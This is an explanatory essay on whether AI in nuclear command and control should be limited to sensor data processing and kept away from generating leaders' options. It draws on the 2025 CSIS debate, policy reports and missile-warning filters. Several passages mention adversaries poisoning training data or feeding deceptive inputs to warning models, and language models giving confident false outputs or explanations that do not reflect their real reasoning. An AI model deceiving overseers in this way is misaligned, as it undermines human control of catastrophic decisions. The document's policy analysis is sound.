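# AI in Nuclear Command and Control: Data Processing and Sensing versus Generative Decision Support

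## How nuclear warning and command work, and where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of satellites, radars, command posts, radio links, procedures and people that a state uses to direct its nuclear forces. One proposal would let AI in this network process sensor data and pick out patterns, such as the heat of a rising missile, but would keep it from writing, or helping to write, the options a leader chooses from.

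The United States, France, the United Kingdom and China have all said that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the report of a workshop of thirty officials and experts. But even a president who decides alone relies on information from other people and machines. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks this information poses a harder problem than the launch decision, on which there is already agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he warns that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in the information they act on. The proposed line separating data processing and sensing from generative decision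 support is one answer to the question of which information AI may supply.

### From a heat signature to an order

US arrangements for nuclear warning and command are fairly well documented. If someone launched an intercontinental missile at the United States, satellites would detect the booster's infrared signal within minutes of liftoff (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom would then track the missile through the middle of its flight. US attack assessment deliberately draws on "two independent information sources using different physical principles" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026), so sunlight that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor should not also cause one in a radar.

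Software raises an alert when the data pass a preset threshold, such as a strong enough heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that in the United States this happens only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, thinks that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the President. Both can be true if someone calls the President before a second system confirms the threat, as one would roughly expect when time is short.

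In the next stage, assessment, computers calculate each weapon's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target, and analysts compare the tracks with intelligence to judge whether the alarm is genuine. Meanwhile, officers convene a series of conferences over secure lines. Hays describes a sequence in which participants review the warning data in an initial threat conference, hold a missile attack conference as the signs of a launch grow stronger, and oversee the sending of any order in an execution conference. The participants, who follow a script, include the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces.

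If the President wants to respond, a military aide opens the briefcase known as the football, which holds war plans and the means to communicate. The President confirms their identity with codes from a card and chooses from the available options. Staff prepared most of these in advance, though Strategic Command can also adapt options to the crisis. The President has sole authority over this decision. Advisers may offer counsel if the President seeks it, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) notes that they must then transmit and implement the order. Any influence they have comes before the order, through the assessment they give and the options they present, which is a large part of why it matters who or what writes them.

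The Pentagon's command centre works with Strategic Command to turn the decision into an emergency action message, which is a short encrypted order. It sends the message simultaneously by satellite, ordinary radio, and very-low-frequency transmissions that reach submerged submarines. Crews authenticate the message, and two people must act together at the critical points. After that, commanders can still recall bombers but cannot disable an intercontinental missile in flight.

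An older edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that, to retaliate before an attack degrades US weapons or the command system, everyone from the first analyst to the launch crew has to finish within the incoming missile's flight time. Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic weapons. Satellite detection takes the first few minutes, and radar confirmation has to wait until the missile comes into view. The remaining time has to cover assessment, conferences, the President's choice and transmission of the order, so a longer conference leaves the President less time to decide. Hays doesn't give a separate time for each of these steps, and the split would depend on where the missile came from.

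The President's deadline for deciding how to respond to an attack is partly a matter of policy. A state can plan to launch on warning, wait for the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack before responding, and the United States deliberately leaves its own intention unclear. Using AI to give the President more time is therefore one remedy among several. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop made this point, and added that nobody had yet compared AI with changes of doctrine that might work as well with less risk.

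Many nuclear crises would also begin well before any missile is launched. Shanahan observes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate. The hypothetical war in Hays's study starts with months of cyberattacks, a collapse of diplomacy, and Russian mobile missiles leaving their bases, all before any launch. In those weeks analysts write estimates, planners rework options, and leaders can send a paper back with questions. An AI system would have far more to produce than in a crisis that begins with a launch, but people would also have time to check its output. When a crisis does begin with a launch, the options already exist because planners draft them in advance to save minutes. An AI system that helped draft them would have had its influence months earlier, and the president would see only the finished options.

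### NC2, NC3 and the five functions

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear operations, which in the United States belongs to the President. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which writers often confuse with NC2, consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and personnel used to exercise that authority. By some estimates, the US NC3 system includes about 250 separate ground, air and space systems.

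US doctrine divides NC2 into five functions. The table gives each with one use of AI that somebody has proposed or thinks plausible.

| Function | What it covers | A possible use of AI | Who describes the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining nuclear forces | Forecasting which components will fail, so that crews replace them in time | Federation of American Scientists |
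| Planning | Developing and modifying plans for nuclear use | Generating strike options and reordering them as intelligence changes | Saltini and colleagues |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Finding military hardware in satellite images | Federation of American Scientists |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about nuclear use | Simulating how an adversary might react to a US move | Hays |
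| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute, terminate or disable | Detecting jamming and rerouting messages around it | Hays |

The proposed line clearly permits the use under situation monitoring and forbids the one under planning. Almost no one worries about maintenance forecasts. The simulation under decision-making is harder to classify. It doesn't produce options, but commanders present leaders with options and their expected effects, and a simulated reaction is an expected effect.

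The boundaries between the listed functions are not fixed. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy divided the same activities into a different set of five, with warning as a separate category. Cortino and Murphy expect the functions to blur in a real crisis, as people work under time pressure with conflicting information.

### Detection models and generative models

Older warning software follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as raising an alert when a signal exceeds a set value. A machine-learning model instead learns its behaviour from data.

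To build a detection model, engineers collect sensor readings with known labels ("missile plume", "sunlit cloud") and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Given a new reading *x*, the model computes a score *s*(*x*), say 0.97 for "missile plume", and the system reports a launch if *s*(*x*) is at least some threshold *t*. Lowering *t* catches fainter launches but lets through more false alarms, so choosing *t* involves judging whether a missed launch or a false alarm is worse.

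There are two good ways to check a detection model's output. Before the model enters service, engineers can run it on labelled readings that were not used to train it and count the misses and false alarms. In service, operators can compare its interpretation of the infrared data with radar. But the model is easier to check under ordinary conditions than for a massed nuclear attack, because there are many test firings and space launches to learn from and no real attack of that kind. The Federation of American Scientists report lists poor performance under unfamiliar conditions among the known faults of AI systems, along with vulnerability to small changes in the input that no human would notice.

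A generative model produces new content. The main example is the large language model, which processes text in small pieces. It estimates the probability of each possible next piece given all the earlier ones, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Training on a huge body of writing makes the estimates good enough to produce fluent summaries, forecasts and plans. The procedure does not guarantee that a fluent sentence is true, and these models sometimes produce false statements with no outward sign of error.

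Some kinds of generated text are easier to check than others. An analyst can compare a factual sentence with the report it came from, and a planner can verify that the aircraft in a proposed strike have the range for it. Nobody can check a prediction such as "a limited strike on this base would lead the adversary to pause" in the same way. Shanahan points out that states have used nuclear weapons in conflict only twice and have seriously considered it in relatively few crises, so a model has very little real experience to learn from and must draw on war games and theory. Options missing from a generated list are also hard to notice.

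This difference in how well people can check the results is probably the best initial reason for the proposed line, but it does not correspond perfectly to the kind of model. Speakers at the Federation's workshop were less worried about outputs that humans can validate without time pressure than about outputs meant to support a rapid decision. By that test, a generated scenario for a training course is safer than a missile detection with twenty minutes to impact, even though the detection falls on the more acceptable side of the proposed line.

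### The steps between sensing and options

Several tasks come between a sensor reading and a list of options, and an AI system could do any of them. In the missile example, a model *classifies* a hot spot as a rocket plume. Software then *fuses* that detection with a radar track and reports from elsewhere into one event. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that runs aerospace warning, has a tool named Pathfinder that does this with data from more than 300 sensors, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Fusion is mostly data processing, although a person or a system must judge whether two detections belong to the same object.

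Then a person or a program *summarises* the event for people who have no time to read the raw data. Wording and layout start to matter at this stage. The Federation of American Scientists report gives the example of a green box with the words "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red one with "missile launch preparation detected", which might describe the same observation. Both are short and arguably accurate, but they would affect a tired official differently.

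A system may *predict* where a warhead will land, which is a physics problem whose answer is known within half an hour. Predicting what an adversary intends is a different kind of problem, and participants in the Federation's workshop counted predicting adversary behaviour among the risky uses. A system may also *rank* things. Ranking radar tracks by urgency directs an operator's attention, but ranking responses by merit requires a view about which outcomes are better, and is close to giving advice. Finally, a system may *generate* the response options.

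On a strict reading, data processing on this path ends after fusion. On a lenient one, it continues until just before the last step. A model that puts the chance of an imminent attack at 80 per cent generates no text or options, so read literally, it counts as permitted data processing. Yet that estimate could influence a president more than any generated text. The type of model is little help in drawing the line, because a language model can classify an image and a model that only outputs scores can rank war plans.

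Software also already provides some of the decision support that the line would forbid, though not necessarily using AI. Saltini and colleagues describe programs in command centres that rapidly present options and their consequences, and planning tools that let commanders explore "what-if" scenarios. Their account relies on open sources and, in places, inference, so the details may be wrong. If the broad picture is right, the line would restrict a new way of producing options in a setting where machines have long displayed them.

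### The human in the loop

Having a *human in the loop* means that some step cannot proceed without a person's decision, but the phrase does not specify which step. A person may have to approve only the launch order, or may also have to confirm the missile detection and approve the assessment. US policy extends the requirement to actions critical to informing the President's decision.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, is the standard reason for doubting that a human in the loop is enough protection. The formal authority to overrule a machine does little good if the person who holds it never uses it, and people rely on machines most when they have little time, the stakes are enormous and they already distrust their opponent, as in a nuclear alert. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, an officer would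 be unlikely to contradict an AI system that announced an enemy launch. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, rejected a computer's false warning of American missiles in 1983, but the report treats him as an exception.

The bias affects both sensing and generative decision support, and if anything the traditional example concerns sensing. Shanahan adds that the opposite error, instinctively dismissing a correct output, can be just as calamitous. Officers therefore need some independent ground for believing or disbelieving a particular output, such as the second sensor, rather than training to be suspicious of computers.

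### What is publicly known about present use

Much of the record is classified, and the open sources conflict. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 decision procedures. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had reported that participants in its workshop broadly understood that AI was already in parts of both, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

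Much of this disagreement seems to be about what counts as "AI". The Federation's report includes "classic AI", meaning programs that follow written rules. According to the report, American early warning uses this kind of AI, and the United States is probably exploring machine learning. Mishra and Reiner also classify missile-warning software as rule-based AI. The software identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators for validation. By that definition, AI has been in the system for half a century, because the warning satellites of the 1970s recognised infrared signatures automatically. If "AI" means only models that learn from data, there is much less public evidence of its use. The clearest named example is Pathfinder, which Mishra and Reiner discuss under machine learning.

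Definitions do not resolve the whole conflict, however. In the same article, Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" decision-making. That looks like evidence of an intention, at least for the United States. Shanahan's sentence holds only if "directly" and "formal" are read strictly. He considers it almost certain that AI will spread into neighbouring systems.

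Saltini and colleagues go further and find it highly likely that the most advanced AI is already being integrated. They base this partly on the work that OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop large language models, have done with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak support, because those projects involve research and testing models for nuclear risks at institutions that design warheads, and they do not place a language model in a command post. Participants in the Federation's workshop thought that much of the American system was too old to run modern AI in operations at all.

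The Federation's report found it unclear from public reporting whether any generative models were part of NC3. They could still affect it from outside. US agencies have been piloting such tools for general work, and a passage that a model drafted for an ordinary intelligence assessment can end up in a nuclear planning paper with nothing to show that a model wrote it. Shanahan therefore wants US national security leaders to require disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options.

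## The January 2025 debate and the argument for limiting AI to data processing

On 24 January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a public debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer, spoke for the motion. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons and is now at the Center for a New American Security, spoke against it. Neither wanted a machine to authorise a launch. The transcript, CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), shows that both accepted some AI in the steps between the sensors and the President but disagreed about where its use should end.

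### Mineiro's case: time, and work that computers do well

Mineiro began by claiming that AI is appropriate across almost the entire NC3 system, except for automated authority to release weapons. She admitted that this was probably a little exaggerated for the occasion.

Her main argument was that AI could give the President more time to think about the consequences of striking back. An intercontinental missile leaves roughly 25 to 30 minutes for a response, and more of those minutes would remain for the decision if machines classified the threat and worked out its flight path faster. She said computers are good at this work because it consists of finding patterns and deviations in more data than people could read. Neither speaker estimated how many minutes AI would save. The saving can't exceed the time that processing takes now, and a missile would come into radar view no sooner. Scharre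 doubted that the extra minutes would be useful if they came with an algorithm's prediction, since leaders might spend them wondering whether to believe it.

Mineiro also pointed out that AI is already used in chip design, signal processing and the analysis of missile-warning data. But much of the AI in American warning systems seems to follow rules that programmers wrote, so its long use there is little evidence about models that learn from data.

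She also wanted AI used for wargames, exercises and force planning, including thinking about how the United States would use a nuclear weapon. That is hard to reconcile with limiting AI to data processing, because planning produces a president's options. But she narrowed her position during the debate. She did not expect AI to be "co-generating" the American response, and said it could not replace rigorous planning. Later she called generative "co-development" in nuclear command less compelling than data crunching, and in closing she said that AI becomes less effective and less appropriate as the decision on a counter-strike approaches.

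These remarks are the closest anyone in the debate came to the proposed limit, but they express a preference, and Mineiro never proposed prohibiting AI-generated options. The legal definition of AI that she read out at the start even covers systems that formulate options for action. Her remarks are easy to miss because Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, a press report published the same day, covers her case for pattern recognition but omits her comments on generative AI.

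### Scharre's case: missing data, novelty and false confidence

Scharre's central objection was that AI learns from data, and there are no data on nuclear war. In a crisis, a model would face conditions outside its training data, where he said AI systems are "effectively blind and unable to adapt". A good peacetime record would make this more dangerous, because operators would trust the system before it failed. His examples were self-driving cars that drove well for long stretches before hitting parked vehicles, and the Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators nominally in control.

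Scharre used Stanislav Petrov's false alarm of 1983 to show what a model would lack. Petrov thought that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the Soviet warning satellites were new and might be malfunctioning. Neither consideration was in the sensor data. Scharre said that an AI in Petrov's place would have done whatever it had been trained to do.

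Nuclear command also requires unusually high reliability. The weapons must always be available to the President and must never go off without authorization. Scharre thought that a system that is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time would be useless for this job, though fine for many others. Adversaries would also try to make such a system fail by feeding it deceptive inputs or corrupting its training data in ways that ordinary testing doesn't reveal.

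The CSIS discussant, Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, asked whether the human failures Scharre had listed suggested that human judgement needs help. In one of them, in 2007, the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them across the country without noticing. Scharre accepted simple automated checks but said the comparison with self-driving cars was discouraging for anything more complex. Developers improved those cars by putting them on real roads and having some accidents, and he argued that learning this way would be unacceptable in nuclear command.

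Andrews's point about missing data also applies to people, since no living officer or president has experienced nuclear war. The lack of data is therefore an argument against AI only if people cope better without data. Scharre believes they do, and Petrov's case is good evidence that one person did.

Scharre's closing remarks were more permissive than his opening. He said that using computer vision to identify and track a mobile missile launcher is "absolutely" a sensible application. A model that predicts a surprise attack would be a terrible one, he said, because there are no data for it and the right answer depends heavily on context. Neither system writes options, so the proposed line, read literally, would allow both, whereas Scharre would forbid the second.

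The debate format probably made his opening more heated. A year earlier, he and his colleague Michael Depp had argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, published by War on the Rocks, that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning if militaries implemented it properly.

### Who accepts sensing and resists generated options

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, comes closest to stating the line between data processing and decision support. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), he argues that an AI application is less risky when people can compare its output with a clear ground truth. AI is therefore better suited to optimisation, such as finding the best flight path for a cruise missile, than to judging intent or recommending courses of action.

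Lin does not turn this into a prohibition, though. Ground truth is one of six conditions on his list, along with low stakes, a commercial counterpart to learn from, enough time for human review, the ability to separate the AI from the rest of the system, and some way to limit the damage if it fails. Missile warning has high stakes and leaves little time for review. Selecting targets in advance allows more time, and Lin uses it as his example of an application that people can review carefully. He thinks nobody can combine the six conditions into one score, so his framework does not rank every use of sensing above every use of planning.

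After workshops with experts from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, distinguished generative AI from systems that classify or group data. She called for a moratorium on integrating high-risk models into NC3, with large language models as the leading example, because these models are opaque, produce confident but false outputs, and are vulnerable to cyberattack. Some of these concerns also apply to detection, since a modern image classifier can be nearly as opaque as a language model. By 2025, Saltini and colleagues were describing warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle in which the same predictive software could serve all three, which makes a clean division harder to maintain.

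Shanahan accepts that AI might help stability by improving early warning, but he considers today's language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. At a minimum, he wants AI-generated material to be disclosed as such. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), Marion Messmer of Chatham House, a British policy institute, also sees a use for AI in early warning, but only if the risks are better understood.

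There is a fair amount of agreement that AI is better suited to sensing than to proposing what to do. None of these authors, however, goes as far as a flat rule that allows AI for sensing and forbids it from generating options.

### The argument, premise by premise

The best case for the rule combines their reasons with some of Mineiro's and Scharre's:

1. Detection has a checkable answer. Either a missile has left its silo or it hasn't.
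2. Missile launches supply training data, and nuclear crises do not.
3. A classification is a bounded output. The model can return only one of a few labels, or a score.
4. Generated options frame the choice. A leader picks from what is on the page and may never learn what is missing.
5. Responsibility for the options should rest with people.
6. Therefore AI may process sensor data but should not generate, or help to generate, the options.

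Premise 1 holds in testing, but less reliably during an alert. Lin's best counterexample is from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. He thinks an AI that fused all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack for real, because a realistic tape contains the same signals a real attack would produce. The AI would have classified the data correctly even though no attack was under way. Only someone who could look beyond those data would have caught the mistake. An independent feed from the radar sites might also catch it, but the safeguard would then be the second feed, not the quality of the model.

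Mistakes in detection are easier to learn from than mistakes in option-writing. After a false alarm, everyone eventually finds out that no missile was coming, and engineers can use the error to improve the detector. But when a leader chooses one option in a crisis, nobody learns what the others would have done.

Premise 2 belongs with premise 1, because answers that people could check in principle are of little use until there are enough of them for a model to learn from. Test firings and space launches provide such answers, but nuclear crises are too rare to provide enough, and will hopefully remain so. Researchers can put language models through simulated crises, as in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), but a model trained on them also learns the designers' assumptions about how adversaries behave.

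Premise 3 adds little to the argument. A single "yes" to the question of whether an attack is under way is as tightly bounded as an output can be, and no output in the whole system is more dangerous. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation worries about this case, in which a warning of a non-existent attack looks accurate. Labels can carry conclusions too. Depp and Scharre, in their War on the Rocks article, also use the example of a fuelling alert worded as preparation for launch, which differs from a plain fuelling alert only in its label.

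Premise 4 is important, but human staff have also framed choices for every president, so it counts against AI in particular only if there is some reason why a machine's framing is worse. One possible reason is that a president can ask a planner why an option is missing. A language model can also generate an answer, but Scharre noted in the CSIS debate that its explanation may not be the real cause of its output. He conceded that this is sometimes true of people, so the difference is one of degree. Experiments are needed to establish how far generated scenarios shift people's judgement. A stronger reason, which comes from the first two premises, is that people have no reliable way to test whether a model's options are good, so its framing enters the decision unchecked.

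Premise 5 can mean two things. If it is about accountability, it does not distinguish using AI to generate options from using it for sensing. Mineiro maintained that a person is accountable for the decision because a person makes it. The moderator, Heather Williams, then asked about AI used for situational awareness, which the proposed limit allows. She asked whether one could always trace who was responsible if something went wrong, and Mineiro said no.

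Alternatively, premise 5 is a moral claim that a human should write any proposal to kill on this scale. Lin writes that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a role in nuclear decisions, and that people who don't genuinely fear nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to make them. This supports having a human choose more directly than it supports having a human draft the options, though an officer horrified by a target might question it before it reaches the President. The moral claim would justify limiting AI to data processing however much AI improved, but readers who reject the claim will want a different justification.

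Premises 1 and 2 support allowing AI in detection because they explain how anyone could establish that a detector works. The reason for keeping AI away from options is that neither premise holds there and that, according to premise 4, an untested output would matter so much. Premise 3 could be dropped without loss. The remaining argument is about whether people can check the output, and it supports the distinction between sensing and generating only where that distinction matches what people can and can't check. It doesn't match for a prediction of surprise attack, which comes from sensor data but which nobody can check.

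### How far the data objection reaches into detection

Scharre's objection about missing data is stronger against AI that judges a crisis than against AI that spots a launch. Regular rocket launches provide real data, and the physics of a burning booster is the same in war and peace. Engineers could also run a new detector alongside the existing software for years and compare the two on every real launch, without anyone acting on the new detector's output. That would avoid much of the problem he raised about self-driving cars, which had to learn on roads where mistakes killed people.

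Limiting AI to data processing would not fully avoid the lack of training data. No one has recorded a massed nuclear attack, with hundreds of boosters rising together, satellites under attack and communications failing. A new type of missile might also fly a path unlike anything in the training set. An adversary has every reason to create conditions that the detector has never encountered, whereas no one is trying to deceive it in a peacetime trial. And because real attacks almost never happen, nearly every alarm from even an excellent detector will be false.

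American practice already requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor. In 2024, Depp and Scharre asked whether AI should face an equivalent rule, with two independent systems that use different algorithms and learn from different data. An adversary who found an input that fooled one system would then have to fool the other as well. This seems sensible, but two algorithms reading the same infrared image would share any fault in the sensor, so a second algorithm would supplement a second sensor and couldn't replace it.

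Options written by a language model can't be checked against a launch record or radar return. If two models produced matching lists of options, that would show only that the models agreed. More capable models have not changed the fact that there are no training data for fighting nuclear wars. The defence analyst Peter W. Singer was still raising this basic objection in June 2026, in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

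### Novelty after 2025

The claim that AI is "blind and unable to adapt" to novelty has held up less well, and is no longer true of the best systems. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that the solver has not seen before. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Early language models solved almost none of these, but the best recent ones solve nearly all of them. Scores on a harder second version have also risen steeply.

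Solving such puzzles does not show that a model could be relied on in a nuclear crisis. Each puzzle comes with worked examples of its rule, but nobody can give a president worked examples of how a particular adversary responds to a limited strike. Each puzzle also has a correct answer that can be checked, whereas people argue for decades about whether a leader handled a crisis well. The puzzles are also not designed by an opponent who is studying the solver and adjusting.

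A high score also applies to one model with its supporting software, and would be weak evidence of how a different system built by a military contractor for a command post would perform. The score is an average over puzzles and does not provide a failure rate for a task that nobody has scored.

The proposed line would mostly exclude large general-purpose models, which are the source of the progress on unfamiliar tasks. That progress does not improve a narrow detector trained on rocket plumes. A current language model might well generate Petrov's question of why there were only five missiles, which a plume detector cannot do. Whether the language model would give the question the right weight during an alert is unknown. Even so, anyone defending the line in 2026 should base the case on the difficulty of checking generated options and drop the idea that AI can't handle anything new.

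### McGuire's narrower prohibition

Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and later on AI policy at the White House, would prohibit much less. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast, he called the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI has to be throughout the system and will greatly benefit early warning and detection, but that the decision to employ nuclear weapons must stay with the President.

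McGuire's argument rests partly on weighing risks against benefits. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the first use would lead to consequences that nobody can control, so automating the decision to make that first use would be enormously risky. It would also bring little benefit, because the American system is already designed to let a president decide within minutes, even under attack. After the first use, he expects people to delegate a great deal, some of it to AI. He is tempted to add a second firm rule, against fully autonomous nuclear weapons, but sees no obvious place for others, given where the technology is going and the military advantage of automation.

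His rule is clear, and it also permits AI-generated options. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official who took part in the same conversation, described how they might be useful. In a large nuclear war, AI could recommend leaving out targets that another strike had already destroyed, or targets that mattered little to the President's political objective. People could hardly track all this in real time, and fewer wasted strikes would presumably mean fewer deaths.

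Vaddi's two examples involve different kinds of questions. Satellites or aircraft may be able to establish whether a target still exists, but deciding whether destroying it serves a political objective requires a judgement about how the other side will respond. Vaddi regards nuclear use as inherently political, and thinks AI might give planners a reasonable starting point for scenarios before people take over.

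The main objection to McGuire's position is a case that Lin describes, in which AI runs the whole chain from satellite data to a confident recommendation and no human is involved until the national leader hears it. A person still makes the decision, so the rule is satisfied, but that person knows only what the AI has supplied. McGuire would presumably answer that the systems must first be safe and reliable, which he does require. Engineers have at least a partial idea of how to show this for detection but not for recommendations, and this is where he and a defender of the proposed line really disagree.

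The Pentagon seems in no hurry to settle the matter. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) said in June that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat", although some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3. The department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Officers may therefore be used to AI-drafted plans for conventional war well before anyone decides whether nuclear planners can use them.

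## Machine learning in missile warning

Missile warning is the best case for the proposed line between sensing and generative decision support, because engineers can train a detection model on recorded launches and check its output. The crews could also use the help. Sodders (2023) writes in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an official US Space Force article, that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event.

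### What detection models do with heat and radar data

Infrared satellites detect missiles by their heat, but they also pick up other sources, such as wildfires, gas flares and sunlight reflected off cloud tops. Software links the bright spots in successive images into a track. A missile's track climbs and accelerates for a few minutes, then disappears when the motor burns out, whereas a fire stays in place. A machine-learning model can combine dozens of measurements instead of applying a fixed limit to each, so it can accept a dim track that moves like a missile and reject a bright one that doesn't. Radar detects satellites and debris as well as warheads, and a model can sort these in much the same way.

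Once a track looks like a rocket, a model can compare its infrared signature with those of earlier launches. Missile types differ in how brightly and how long they burn, and in when their stages separate. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes this comparison as a way to check whether a warning is credible. A match identifies the booster but not always its purpose, because some countries have used the same boosters for missiles and satellite launches.

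Predicting where a warhead will land mostly doesn't need machine learning. After the motor stops, the warhead coasts under gravity, and a Missile Defense Agency official explained in Fox News' *Pentagon pursues AI for space war to stop anti-satellite weapons* (2019) that a mathematical formula gives its speed, trajectory and point of impact. The formula needs very good measurements, because for a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres, an error of one metre per second in the speed at burnout moves the predicted impact by roughly six kilometres. This is one reason later radar tracking matters. Machine learning might add more for hypersonic gliders, which turn within the atmosphere, but there are far fewer glider flights to train a model on.

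Agahi also suggests using AI to find faulty sensors. A model learns what a sensor's readings normally look like and flags unusual patterns. Missing data is much less of a problem here because the model needs only records of ordinary operation, which the warning system produces continuously.

### Northrop Grumman's filter

The best-documented recent American example is a filter that the defence company Northrop Grumman developed for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of US missile-warning satellites. The idea won an internal Space Force competition in 2022. In January 2024, the defence technology publication C4ISRNET reported that the company expected to deliver the filter in early 2025. John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so better satellites had made it harder to pick out the real ones. The company trained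 the filter on real data and planned to add new examples as other countries changed their weapons.

Sodders reports that in a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, gives the same figure for the system's satellites in geosynchronous orbit. If the filter achieved this reduction in operation, crews would see about 240 false alarms for each real event instead of 1,200. False alarms would take up much less of their attention, although almost every alarm would still be false.

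The claim about real events is harder to judge, because Sodders doesn't say how many of the tracks were real. If real tracks were as rare in the trial as in operations, there were only about 83. With no misses in 83 tracks, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If half the tracks were real, the same result would be strong evidence of a very low miss rate.

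The accounts also differ on what happens to a track the filter rejects. Sodders describes a filter that reduces the number of false events operators see. Stengel describes one that labels a track as probably not a missile but still shows it to an operator, who decides. Hiding rejected tracks saves operators more work, but they cannot correct the filter's mistakes on tracks they never see. For nuclear warning, labelling rejected tracks seems clearly better, at least until the filter has a long record on real launches.

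No public announcement seems to have confirmed that the filter entered service on schedule, and Agahi still describes its benefits as conditional on success.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's plan

In September 2026 the Pentagon was seeking software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's commercial technology office, issued the call for proposals, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. DIU says existing tools have difficulty telling apart objects that fly close together.

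The software would have to display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It would normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. These figures are requirements, which companies had until 24 September to answer, so they don't show how well any system performs. DIU doesn't mention nuclear command, though a better picture of missile threats would be an obvious input to it.

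Beyond detecting events, DIU wants the software to attribute them to particular actors, uncover "predictive threat behaviors", and send alerts with confidence scores to analysts or directly into automated workflows. All of this counts as processing sensor data on a lenient reading of the proposed line, but engineers can't check a prediction of behaviour the way they can check a plume detector. DIU does ask for visible reasoning and for records of where each piece of data came from. These records would be especially useful in a warning system, because an officer could use them to see whether two apparently separate warnings began with the same satellite.

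DIU is also seeking sensors that can help distinguish decoys from real missile threats, according to a February 2026 notice reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*.

### Three false alarms

Of the three best-known Cold War false alarms, only one was a classification error.

The American false alarm of November 1979 came from a misloaded training tape. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the tape would almost certainly have fooled an AI too. Officers resolved the alarm by checking with the warning sites, which had detected no missiles.

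In June 1980, American displays showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing and made little sense. A faulty chip in a communications computer was putting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. A better classifier would not have helped, because the sensors were working and had correctly detected nothing. A routine check that each message arrived as sent, which doesn't require AI, would probably have caught the fault. A model that flagged unusual patterns in the messages might have caught it too.

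A better classifier might have prevented the Soviet alarm of September 1983, which Stanislav Petrov judged to be false. The alarm is usually attributed to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which lined up with the satellites' view and looked like missile plumes. A model trained on enough such reflections could have rejected them, but the satellites were new, and there may have been few or no examples of that alignment. Soviet ground radars did not confirm an attack. Engineers later reduced the problem by comparing the readings with those of a satellite in a different orbit.

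Better classification is therefore worth having, but it would not have addressed the causes of the 1979 and 1980 false alarms. In every case, the most dependable remedy was information that had not passed through the faulty part of the system.

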